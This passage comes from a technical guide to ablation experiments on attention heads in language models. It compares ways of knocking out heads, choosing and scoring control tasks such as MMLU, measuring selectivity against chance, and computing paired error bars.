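Li and Janson measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. They removed each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. By their reasoning, most of the damage from the older methods came from spoofing.

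The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, because they consider it perhaps the best of the earlier methods where a suitable altered prompt exists. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. These results suggest that zeroing is the outlier, but they don't prove that optimal ablation gives the right ranking, since counterfactual ablation also has flaws. The evidence covers one small model, one kind of sentence and the removal of single components, so knocking out ten or fifty heads could have different effects.

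The choice of method also affects tests of sufficiency. Li and Janson searched for circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour better than the one Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. With mean, resampled or counterfactual values in the rest of the model, they found smaller circuits that did 84 to 85% less damage. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less, so the hand-traced circuit looks close to the best possible only under that method.

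Optimal ablation has limits too. A head that normally carries exact information may have no neutral value, in which case some spoofing remains. Li and Janson acknowledge that the fitted constant may bring out mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task, although they think this unlikely for complex tasks. The best constants also depend on which other heads are missing, so a researcher with 99 random comparison sets has to fit new constants for each one.

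Li and Janson point out that it is almost impossible to switch off a component inside a network without producing unfamiliar activations. The components' values nearly determine one another, so changing one while leaving the rest alone creates a combination that the model has almost certainly never processed. This is a problem only if later layers respond badly to that combination. Training the model with dropout, which sets random components to zero, can make zeroing safe because later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. But this produces a different model, which probably spreads its work over more components.

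### Which prompts to average over

The mean also depends on which prompts are averaged. For Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector heads, the average output over intact prompts can itself signal to the model which task to do. If a researcher averages over deduction prompts and then tests on deduction, the knockout leaves that information in place, so the head may appear unimportant.

Optimal ablation has the same weakness if researchers fit the constant to deduction prompts alone, since the constant can supply anything those prompts share. Averaging over general-knowledge questions has the opposite problem, because the head would then indicate the wrong kind of task on a deduction prompt. This spoofing could exaggerate the damage to deduction while leaving general knowledge untouched.

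A mixture of target prompts, control prompts and ordinary text is a reasonable compromise because it favours neither task and removes most of the information about which task the model is doing. Researchers need to report which set they used, because the term "mean ablation" alone doesn't specify the experiment.

### A case for and against zeroing

Choosing how to switch a head off can be hard, as *Thinking Sparks!* shows. It compares a model's circuits before and after training on reasoning, and calls heads found only in the trained model's circuit "reasoning heads" and heads found only in the original model's circuit "base heads". A pilot experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, mean-ablated five heads of each kind. Scores on AMC, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, fell from about 60 to about 50 whichever group was ablated.

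The study used zero ablation in its main experiments because mean ablation barely separated the groups. It therefore treats a large drop "only as evidence of necessity under complete removal".

There is a good case for zeroing the heads. Answers to open-ended problems vary in length, content and stage of reasoning, so the 300th token of one solution has little in common with the 300th token of another, and an average over them has no clear meaning. Zeroing needs no reference prompts and directly tests what happens when a group of heads stops working. It also removes any constant information about the task, which an average might preserve.

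But the pilot's failure to separate the groups suggests that the varying part of the reasoning heads' output matters no more on AMC than that of the base heads. If zeroing then separates the groups, the difference may lie in the heads' constant outputs, as in the example of the head that always adds about 5. Dropping a method because it doesn't show the expected difference also means choosing the method based on the test result.

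In any case, zeroing didn't separate the groups in a consistent direction. The main experiment zeroed between about five and ten heads at a time. It also included a third group, from circuits for the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. In the 1.5B model, the scores were:

| Heads zeroed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
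| Base heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| TriviaQA heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AIME is a harder mathematics competition than AMC, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Zeroing reasoning heads lowered scores more than zeroing base heads on the two AIME sets, but each set has only 30 problems, so the gap is one problem on the 2024 set and two on the 2025 set. Zeroing base heads lowered scores more on GPQA and AMC. On AMC, the benchmark used in the pilot, the score fell 13.2 points with base heads zeroed and 7.2 with reasoning heads zeroed.

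The zeros in the bottom row could mean that the TriviaQA heads are universal heads, or that they have large constant outputs that the rest of the model relies on. Zeroing can't distinguish these explanations, but mean ablation could. In the 7B version of the model, the same kind of knockout raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3 when applied to either the reasoning heads or the base heads, and to 50.0 when applied to the TriviaQA heads.

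The claim is accurate but modest when limited to complete removal. Some of these models do worse on some benchmarks when certain heads output nothing, but this doesn't show that the reasoning heads carry the information that reasoning needs.

### Which tokens, and at which stage

A head has an output at every token position, so researchers also have to decide where to replace it. Li and Janson replaced it everywhere except at the padding token that opens every prompt. Heads may attend to this token when nothing else in the prompt stands out. The outputs there are the same for every prompt, so replacing them would disturb later heads without removing any information about the prompt.

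Li and Janson computed a separate mean at each of the other positions. This works when prompts share a template, but it fails towards the end of the longest prompts. If only one prompt has a 25th token, the mean at that position is that prompt's own value, and the knockout removes nothing. They solved this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Experimenters can also choose when to remove a head. Removing it only while the model processes the prompt tests whether the head helps prepare information for the answer. Removing it only while the model generates the answer tests whether the head helps use that information or carry out later steps. For example, a head that processes the rules of a deduction puzzle might matter only during the prompt, while one that tracks completed steps might matter only during generation.

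A knockout during generation can also affect the target and control tasks unequally. It may alter hundreds of tokens in a written deduction, but only one when the model answers a general-knowledge question with a single letter. Small errors can build up over the deduction even if the heads have nothing to do with logic. Removing the heads at both stages reduces this imbalance but doesn't eliminate it, since the deduction still has more generated tokens.

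### Blocking what a head can read

Researchers can also leave a head running but stop it from attending to chosen tokens. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Culture Within* to study how models respond to false claims about a country's customs. For example, one prompt contains the false claim that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, when the custom is to wait. Llama-3.1-8B followed the real custom in only 18.0% of its answers to such prompts, and Gemma-3-12B in 14.2%.

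For each blocked head, Arif and colleagues set the attention $\alpha_{t \to s}$ from position $t$ to position $s$ to zero:

$$\alpha_{t \to s} = 0 \quad \text{for } s \in S,\; t > T$$

Here $S$ contains the tokens that state the false custom, and $T$ is the last token of the user's message. The model still processes the claim while reading the prompt, but the blocked heads can't retrieve it from those tokens while the model answers.

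Blocking the claim in every head raised the share of correct answers to 58.0% in Llama and 66.5% in Gemma, close to the 58.8% and 68.0% the models reached when the prompt left the claim out. This comparison is an unusually good check that the intervention removes what it should and little else. A knockout of reasoning heads can't be checked this way, because nobody knows how well the model should perform without them.

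Arif and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible within a band of middle layers, which has 128 heads in Llama and 96 in Gemma. They ranked these heads on 200 prompts by how far blocking each one shifted the model towards the correct answer. A rule that they had fixed in advance selected the top eight in each model. On 400 other prompts, the shares of correct answers were:

| Heads blocked from reading the claim | Llama | Gemma |
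|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 14.2% |
| Eight random heads in the band | 20.5% | 13.0% |
| Eight selected heads | 46.5% | 23.5% |
| Every head in the band | 47.0% | 59.0% |

In Llama, blocking the eight selected heads had almost as much effect as blocking the whole band. In Gemma, it had only about a fifth of the band's effect, but blocking the random heads had no clear effect. The selected heads contribute to following false claims in both models, but in Gemma most of the effect is spread over other heads.

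Blocking is more precise than removing a head, since the head can still read the rest of the prompt. But attention weights always add up to 1, so blocking some tokens increases the weights on the others. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the claim and 0.3 and 0.1 to two other tokens, blocking the claim raises those two to 0.75 and 0.25. The head then copies more from tokens it had attended to less, which could itself cause spoofing. To check for such side effects, Arif and colleagues blocked an equally long stretch of text elsewhere in the prompt. This lowered the share of correct answers by 4.2 percentage points in Llama and made no clear difference in Gemma.

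In a deduction test, the method could stop heads from attending to the rules of a puzzle. MMLU's general-knowledge questions contain no such rules, so the method would block nothing and the score could not change. The better control would be to block attention to other text of the same length in the same puzzle.

### Reporting two methods

No single replacement value is right for every experiment, so researchers should run at least two methods with different weaknesses. Zero ablation and a mean over mixed prompts make a practical pair. Zeroing may remove a constant that the rest of the model needs, and the mean may leave useful information in place. The amount of damage will usually differ between methods, so researchers should report whether both rank the head sets in the same order.

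Suppose a study compares one target set of heads with 19 random sets. If removing the target set does the most damage with both zeroing and mean replacement, the p-value is 0.05 for both, and the conclusion doesn't depend on the method. If the target set ranks first with zeroing but seventh with mean replacement, the second p-value is 0.35. The researchers should then report that the model needs some output from these heads, but that they have no good evidence that it needs the information in that output.

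Very different methods can give similar results. When Arif and colleagues blocked attention in every layer, the share of correct answers rose by 40.0 points in Llama and 52.2 in Gemma. When they instead overwrote the model's internal state at the claim's tokens before the middle band, using an average taken from the rest of the scenario, it rose by 43.0 and 54.0 points.

*Thinking Sparks!* has an example of the opposite, from an intervention on a set of heads in Qwen3-8B with the model's explicit reasoning mode switched off. Zeroing the heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6, but halving their output lowered it to 20.0. Either result alone would have suggested a clear role for the heads, but the two suggest opposite roles. The test has only 30 problems, so these changes are a gain of two problems and a loss of three, and chance may explain both.

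## Choosing the control tasks: what a general-knowledge benchmark can rule out

After researchers disable the heads, they use the control task to check whether the damage extends beyond the target capability. A stable MMLU score suggests that it doesn't, but only if broader damage would have lowered the score. That depends on the benchmark's questions and how researchers run it.

### What MMLU contains

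*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Online workers without specialist training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using educated guesses where they had no exam statistics.

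*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer key, more than one right option or missing information. The estimate is based on 14 experts' recheck of 100 questions from each subject. The share was 57% in the Virology sample and over 10% in Formal Logic. The answer key for one Formal Logic question marks $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as correct and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as wrong, although the two are equivalent.

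These errors make the benchmark less sensitive to damage. If the key is wrong, an intact model that knows the answer gets no mark, so a knockout can't lower its score on that question. Suppose a knockout lowers accuracy by 10 points on sound questions and changes nothing on faulty ones. The overall MMLU score then falls by 9.4 points, which is close to 10, but the Virology score falls by only 4.3.

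Gema and colleagues also found that models did at least as well on the faulty questions in Professional Law and Formal Logic as on the sound ones. They suggest the models may have memorised these questions, along with the wrong answers, during training. A memorised question makes a poor control, because the model may only need to recognise it.

The strongest models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU in 2024. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested 14 models on 20 benchmarks. The best MMLU scores were 87.5% for GPT-4o and 87.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than three points below the estimated expert level. Newer frontier models presumably have less room to improve.

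A knockout can lower the score only if there is room for it to fall, and there is plenty between 87% and 25%. But a strong model answers many questions correctly by a wide margin, and accuracy changes only when a wrong option overtakes the right one. If a knockout lowers the probability of the right option from 0.98 to 0.60, it has clearly damaged the model, but the score stays the same. This is less of a problem in the small open models that most knockout studies use. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 72.6%.

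### Two ways to score an answer

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model up to five solved examples from the same subject, then a new question followed by "Answer:". They took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice and ignored the rest of the vocabulary. A damaged model that would have written "the the the" can therefore still get full marks if it ranks the right letter above the other three.

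The alternative is to let the model write freely and use a program to extract its answer. Sprague and colleagues did this, adapting the program to each benchmark and model. Even with intact models, the program failed to find an answer in up to 15% of responses. A knockout can raise that figure by making the model ramble or stop following the required format. Researchers should report unreadable answers separately, because counting them as wrong confuses a loss of formatting with a loss of knowledge.

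Written answers can reveal damage that letter probabilities miss. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both text and images. They ranked its heads by how strongly each attends from a question to the image that holds the answer, then switched off the top 1%, 5% or 10% and asked questions about long documents. The share of responses that got stuck repeating the same words or characters rose from 1.0% to 6.4% and then to 28.4%. They took the rise to 28.4% as a sign that the knockout had begun to disable heads that do more than retrieve information, and switched off the top 5% in their main experiments.

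### What a stable score rules out

If the MMLU score stays well above the 25% expected from guessing, the model can still read a question, recall facts and choose between options. This rules out a general failure of the model, which knockout can cause. In *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroing about five to ten heads reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero.

The model answers MMLU questions with a letter, so it doesn't have to write a coherent paragraph, copy names accurately from the prompt or keep track of where it is in an argument. A written deduction requires all three. Losing any of these abilities could ruin the deduction score and leave the MMLU score almost unchanged.

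### Why MMLU isn't a pure knowledge test

MMLU also contains questions that require reasoning, including a Formal Logic subject and mathematics questions from elementary to college level. If a set of heads serves deduction in general, removing it should make at least some of these questions harder. A completely unchanged score is therefore not fully reassuring, because the model may answer those questions without using the heads, or it may hardly be able to answer them even with the heads intact.

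Sprague and colleagues offer a simple way to find the questions that involve reasoning. They compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They separated the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total benefit of chain-of-thought. On the others, accuracy was almost the same with or without chain-of-thought.

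A subject's name doesn't always show whether its questions require reasoning. Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought helped in categories such as business because many of those questions involve calculations. Questions in the Moral Scenarios subject require two separate moral judgements, which the model has to combine to find the right option.

The equals sign divides MMLU into two controls, one mostly about calculation and one mostly about knowledge. Researchers should group the questions using the intact model's responses and then keep the groups fixed. Otherwise, if the damaged model writes fewer equations, some questions will switch groups, and the scores from before and after the knockout will no longer be comparable.

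The average can't reveal which kind of question suffered. Suppose 10% of the questions test mathematics or logic, and two different knockouts each lower the MMLU score by 3 points:

| | Mathematics and logic | Everything else | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knockout 1** | −30 points | 0 | −3 points |
| **Knockout 2** | −3 points | −3 points | −3 points |

We would expect the first result from removing a reasoning circuit, while the second looks like mild general damage. If a paper reported only the average, both would appear as a slight fall in general knowledge.

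Researchers should therefore report results by subject or by groups of subjects chosen before the knockout. Groups are often better because some subjects have only about 100 test questions, so their scores have wide error bars. Researchers also need the intact model's score for each subject or group. In the original tests, GPT-3 got 26% in College Chemistry, where guessing would give about 25%, so no knockout could have lowered that score much.

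### Choosing the right letter

A multiple-choice question also tests whether the model can match its answer to a letter. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and Canberra is option C. Besides knowing the capital, the model has to find the letter next to "Canberra" and use it at the end of the prompt, where it predicts the answer. Only attention heads move information between positions, so some of them must be involved, and they may well be different from the heads that help recall the capital.

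If a knockout includes the heads that pick the answer letter, MMLU accuracy could fall towards 25% even though the model still knows the answers. If the target task is multiple choice and the control isn't, losing the ability to pick a letter would instead look like losing the ability to reason.

A test in the same format that requires no knowledge can detect this. For example, researchers could list four random words labeled A to D and ask the model which letter labels "river". If the damaged model fails, its MMLU score is weak evidence of what it knows. Researchers can then drop the letters and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers. Counting how often the model chooses each letter also helps, since a model that always answers "A" will score about 25% on most sets of questions.

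### The same questions with and without written reasoning

The prompt format can decide whether MMLU survives a knockout. The clearest example is a study of retrieval heads by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. These heads copy information from the prompt into the answer. To find them, Wu and colleagues hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. A head gets credit for a token when two things are true at once: the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence, and the model is writing that same token. The head's retrieval score is:

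$$R(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. About 3 to 6% of heads qualified. Switching off the top 50 lowered every model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50%, while switching off random heads had a much smaller effect.

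They then switched off retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and tested it with and without chain-of-thought on MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue (a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts). Removing retrieval heads significantly hurt the model's performance when it used chain-of-thought. When it gave only an answer, removing either retrieval heads or random heads barely changed its performance.

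The model and the heads were the same in both cases, so a researcher could reach three different conclusions by choosing different formats:

| Target task | Control task | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with chain-of-thought | MMLU, answer only | The heads are specific to mathematical reasoning |
| GSM8K with chain-of-thought | MMLU with chain-of-thought | The heads serve both tasks |
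| GSM8K, answer only | MMLU, answer only | The heads matter for neither task |

The third conclusion is especially weak. Sprague and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 59.2% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought but only 10.2% when it answered directly. If the model that Wu and colleagues used was similar, its direct-answer score could not have fallen much.

Wu and colleagues think direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the MLPs, whereas a model reasoning step by step has to keep referring back to the question. The errors they inspected fit this explanation. Without its retrieval heads, the model overlooked important details in the question and made up others.

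The way they found the heads suggests another reason. Retrieval heads are scored on how often they copy tokens from the prompt into the output. A one-letter answer requires almost no copying, while a written solution often repeats names and numbers from the question. Answer-only MMLU is therefore a poor test of the copying these heads were selected for.

However, removing retrieval heads can also make direct answers less accurate. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four benchmarks of questions about images, including diagrams and geometry problems. Removing the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by an average of 24.3 points when Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly and by 38.8 points when it used chain-of-thought. Removing random heads lowered accuracy much less in both formats.

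The large drop in direct answers probably occurred because many of these questions make no sense without the image, so even a one-letter answer requires the model to retrieve something from it. In one thermodynamics problem, the damaged model replied that it didn't have enough information, although the prompt contained the diagram. Li and colleagues also switched the heads off both while the model processed the prompt and while it answered. In a separate test, switching them off only during the answer did much less damage.

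The model lost an extra 14.5 points with chain-of-thought. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because multi-step reasoning depends more on returning to the evidence. They acknowledge that the model also spent longer generating text with the heads knocked out, which could have caused the extra loss.

### Small errors add up over long answers

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, the accuracy is:

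$$A = p^n$$

Now suppose a knockout does a little damage to everything the model does, lowering $p$ from 0.99 to 0.95. The measured loss depends heavily on the length of the task:

| Steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 95.1% | 77.4% | 17.7 points |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.9% | 30.6 points |
| 20 | 81.8% | 35.8% | 45.9 points |

A ten-step deduction would lose about 31 points and a one-step knowledge question only 4, although the damage to each step is identical.

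The difference in length between real benchmarks is even greater. Sprague and colleagues measured how many characters Llama 3.1 8B writes before its final answer. At roughly four characters per token, we can estimate what would happen if a knockout gave every token a 1-in-1,000 chance of a slip that ruins the answer:

| Benchmark and format | Characters before the answer | Approximate tokens | Right answers lost |
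|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answer only | 19 | 5 | 0.5% |
| MMLU with chain-of-thought | 663 | 166 | 15% |
| GSM8K with chain-of-thought | 834 | 209 | 19% |

The heads appear almost entirely specific to mathematics when the control is answer-only MMLU. Most of that apparent specificity disappears when the model uses chain-of-thought on MMLU too.

We can check for this problem by estimating accuracy per step, $p = A^{1/n}$, from the accuracy $A$ on an $n$-step task. If accuracy on ten-step deductions falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy per step has fallen from about 0.99 to 0.95, which is equivalent to a 4-point loss on a one-step control. But if accuracy on the deductions falls to 10%, accuracy per step has dropped to 0.79, and a general loss of 4 points per step can't explain that.

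This calculation is only a rough guide, because mistakes in real answers aren't independent. Models sometimes correct their errors, which makes long answers more robust than the formula predicts. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

A better check is to vary the length of the target task. Researchers can generate deduction puzzles with one, five or ten steps and match each with a control task of the same length. If the heads are specific to deduction, knocking them out should reduce accuracy more on the puzzles than on the controls, even at one step. If errors are just adding up across steps, accuracy should fall about equally on both at every length.

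Comparison heads help here too, because scores on long tasks often drop whichever heads are removed. In two tests with long documents, Li and colleagues found that removing random heads lowered scores from 48.2% to 32.2% and from 71.2% to 52.6%. Removing retrieval heads lowered them to 5.7% and 8.9%, so this general sensitivity explains some of the damage but far from all of it.

But comparison heads can't rule out the length problem completely. Suppose removing the target heads lowers accuracy per step to 0.95 on every task, while removing random heads lowers it to 0.98. On ten-step deductions, removing the target heads would lower accuracy by about 31 points, and removing the random heads would lower it by about 9. The target heads are clearly more important, but only a control task of similar length can show whether they are specific to deduction.

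### A better set of controls

MMLU is still worth running, since it is cheap and a collapse would be informative. Other controls can rule out explanations that it leaves open:

| Control that survives | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| MMLU, answer only | The model is broken across the board |
| Copying or lookup in the target's format and length | The heads only fetch text from the prompt, or the model can no longer handle the format |
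| Long factual answers | The model can no longer write a long, accurate answer |
| A different kind of reasoning | The heads serve all multi-step reasoning |
| Prediction of ordinary text | The heads support language in general |

**Copying or lookup.** The best-matched control changes only the question in the target task's prompt. Suppose a puzzle contains twenty rules about invented animals, and the model has to chain ten of them to reach a conclusion. The lookup version gives the same twenty rules, names ten of the animals and asks the model to write out the rule for each one. An answer is correct only if all ten rules are right.

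The lookup and deduction versions involve the same strange words and layout, and about the same amount of writing. The main difference is that deduction requires the model to use each conclusion to find the next rule. If the model can still do lookup but not deduction after the knockout, the heads probably do more than fetch text. If it can do neither, they may simply be retrieval heads.

Lookup is usually easier than deduction, so a knockout may impair lookup without lowering the model's accuracy on it. Researchers can make the lookup task harder by adding rules or giving the animals similar names, until the intact model does about equally well on both tasks.

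Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Cognitive Mirrors*. They used GPT-4o to break questions from five reasoning benchmarks into 3,402 smaller ones, and human annotators checked the results. Each smaller question has a label for the mental function it requires, such as finding information in the context (retrieval) or remembering a fact (recall). Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the label from the heads' outputs, and used it to identify the heads most associated with each function. They then reduced those heads' outputs almost to zero.

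They scored each response by its similarity to the intact model's response. A correct answer in very different words could therefore count as damage, while an answer that was wrong both times could count as undamaged. The table gives the percentage of responses that stayed similar:

| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
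| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen, each set of heads mattered mostly for its own function. In Llama, removing the retrieval heads changed recall answers slightly more than removing the recall heads did, so the retrieval heads can't be specific to retrieval. This may be because the prompts included earlier questions and answers, which the model may have used even when it only needed to recall a fact.

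The separation in Qwen also looks less clear on COMET, a second similarity measure. Recall answers scored 79.3 with the retrieval heads knocked out and 89.9 with random heads knocked out.

A control with **long factual answers** might have the model name the capitals of ten countries and write a sentence about each. The model has to keep its place through a long answer, but the facts come from memory instead of the prompt. If it still passes this control after the knockout but fails the lookup task, the problem is probably retrieving facts from the prompt rather than producing a long answer.

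MMLU with chain-of-thought is a convenient substitute, particularly on questions without an equals sign, but the model does almost as well on those questions when it answers directly, so its answers hardly depend on the reasoning it writes. It can make a mistake in that reasoning and still choose the right option, whereas in the list of capitals every item counts toward the score.

A control task can also test a different kind of reasoning. For a claim about deduction, researchers could use arithmetic problems with a similar number of written steps. If the arithmetic score holds up after the knockout, the heads aren't needed for multi-step reasoning in general. If it drops too, either the claim about deduction was too narrow or the heads do something more basic, such as carrying forward intermediate results. When researchers claim that the heads are needed for reasoning in general, arithmetic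 becomes a second target task instead of a control, and a good score after the knockout would count against the claim.

A text-prediction control measures how well the model predicts each token in a sample of books or web pages. The model doesn't have to choose a letter, and no answer has to be extracted from its output. Because every token contributes to the score, this control can reveal damage too small to change the answer to a multiple-choice question. Xu used the same kind of control to test whether a model could still predict stories without the heads that recalled a code word.

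But many tokens are easy to predict from the few words before them, so the average can hide serious damage to a rarer ability, such as recalling a name from several pages earlier. Text prediction is therefore a good check for general damage, but it can't replace a lookup task.

If there is only enough compute for one control besides MMLU, lookup is usually the best choice. It tests format, length and use of the prompt together, which are the main ways a written reasoning task differs from a one-letter answer. If lookup performance survives the knockout, all three become much less likely explanations for the drop in reasoning. If it doesn't, a good next test is long factual answers, which show whether the model has trouble with the prompt or with any long answer.

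## Measuring whether the damage is selective

Equal drops in accuracy can reflect very unequal damage, because part of every multiple-choice score comes from guessing. Suppose a knockout lowers accuracy by 10 points on two tests, from 95% to 85% on true-or-false deduction puzzles and from 45% to 35% on a four-option knowledge test. Guessing gives 50% on the puzzles and 25% on the knowledge test, so the intact model scored 45 points above chance on the puzzles and 20 points above chance on the knowledge test. The knockout has therefore removed less than a quarter of the model's lead over chance in deduction and half of it in knowledge.

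### Retained performance

Retained performance expresses this as a fraction:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - c}{A_{\text{before}} - c}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $c$ is the chance level. In the example, $R$ is 35/45 (78%) for deduction and 10/20 (50%) for knowledge.

If the model can answer a share $k$ of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is $A = k + (1-k)c$, so $k = (A-c)/(1-c)$. $R$ is then the share it can answer without guessing after the knockout, divided by the same share before. That share falls from 90% to 70% in deduction and from 27% to 13% in knowledge. These figures are approximate because real models also make partly informed guesses, for example after ruling out one option.

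Unless chance is subtracted, a model that is only guessing can seem to have kept part of a capability. After Nguyen and colleagues knocked out the deduction heads in Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, it scored 44.6% on ProntoQA and 29.2% on ProofWriter. ProntoQA has two possible answers and their version of ProofWriter has three, so guessing would give about 50% and 33%. Retained performance is therefore zero or slightly below on both. Nguyen and colleagues came to the same conclusion and attributed the scores mainly to guesses that followed incorrect reasoning.

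The chance level $c$ can differ from one divided by the number of options. If 60% of the statements in a true-or-false test are true, a damaged model that always answers "true" scores 60%, so 60% is a safer value for $c$ than 50%. For open questions with written answers, $c$ is close to zero.

Retained performance ($R$) is unreliable when the intact model barely beats guessing, which makes such a task unsuitable as a control. If the model scores 27% on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, losing a single point halves $R$.

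### Three measures of selectivity

Let the loss on a task be $L = 1 - R$. For a target task $T$ and $m$ control tasks, the simplest measure of selectivity subtracts the average control loss from the target loss:

$$S_{\text{average}} = L_T - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j$$

A stricter measure subtracts the loss on whichever control suffers most:

$$S_{\text{worst}} = L_T - \max_j L_j$$

Neither measure uses the comparison heads. The difference in differences does, by calculating $S_{\text{average}}$ for both sets of heads and subtracting one from the other:

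$$S_{\text{DiD}} = S_{\text{average}}(\text{discovered heads}) - S_{\text{average}}(\text{comparison heads})$$

The three can disagree. The following results are invented, with the loss in brackets:

| Task | Chance | Intact | Discovered heads removed | Comparison heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction (target) | 50% | 90% | 60% (75%) | 78% (30%) |
| MMLU | 25% | 65% | 61% (10%) | 63% (5%) |
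| Lookup | 0% | 80% | 24% (70%) | 64% (20%) |
| Long factual answers | 0% | 80% | 72% (10%) | 76% (5%) |

Removing the discovered heads causes an average control loss of 30%, so $S_{\text{average}}$ is 45 points. For the comparison heads, $S_{\text{average}}$ is 30 minus 10, or 20 points, so $S_{\text{DiD}}$ is only 25. Nearly half of the apparent selectivity arises because deduction is easier to disrupt than the average control. $S_{\text{worst}}$ is just 5, since the discovered heads matter almost as much for lookup as for deduction. These heads most plausibly retrieve text from the prompt, even though $S_{\text{average}}$ alone looks like strong evidence of a deduction circuit.

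In raw points, lookup would even seem to suffer more than deduction, with a drop of 56 points against 30.

Averages can also hide damage in published results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that serve a single capability, such as mathematics or coding. They zeroed the top five heads and measured side effects as the average drop on four control benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC Challenge (school science). Zeroing the coding heads in Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, from 37.6% to 2.7%. The average control drop was 3.7 points, but the drop was 0.6 on MMLU and 9.1 on HellaSwag. The damage is still selective by the strictest measure, since the model lost 93% of its original score on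 MBPP and 16% on HellaSwag. But the heads would have looked almost perfectly specific to code if MMLU had been the only control.

A single head in Llama-3.2-3B is a more extreme case. Zeroing it cut the MMLU score from 60.4% to 23.7%, which is no better than guessing, while the other three benchmarks fell by an average of 2.2 points. The average drop across all four is 10.8 points, which hides the collapse on MMLU. Bair and colleagues suspect that the model uses the head for a format shared by multiple-choice knowledge tests.

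They also zeroed five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a difference-in-differences comparison. Zeroing the mathematics heads lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and the control score by 1.0, a gap of 39.6. Zeroing the random heads lowered them by 6.0 and 1.1, a gap of 4.9. The two gaps differ by 34.7 points, so GSM8K's fragility as a benchmark explains little of the apparent selectivity.

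Researchers should report all three measures, along with the loss on each task. $S_{\text{worst}}$ needs the most care because random noise inflates the largest of several losses. Adding controls therefore tends to lower $S_{\text{worst}}$, even if the knockout harms none of them.

### Error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. With $n$ independent questions, the standard error of an accuracy $A$ is:

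$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

At 65% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points on the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set and about 2.1 points on a sample of 500. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score from 500 questions is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

A knockout study needs the error of a difference between two scores. Suppose accuracy on 500 questions falls from 65% to 62%. If the scores came from two separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 3.0 points, and the drop could easily be noise. But the intact and damaged models answer the same questions, so researchers can compare them question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions that change from right to wrong and $g$ the number that change from wrong to right. The standard error of the drop is then:

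$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + g - \frac{(b-g)^2}{n}}$$

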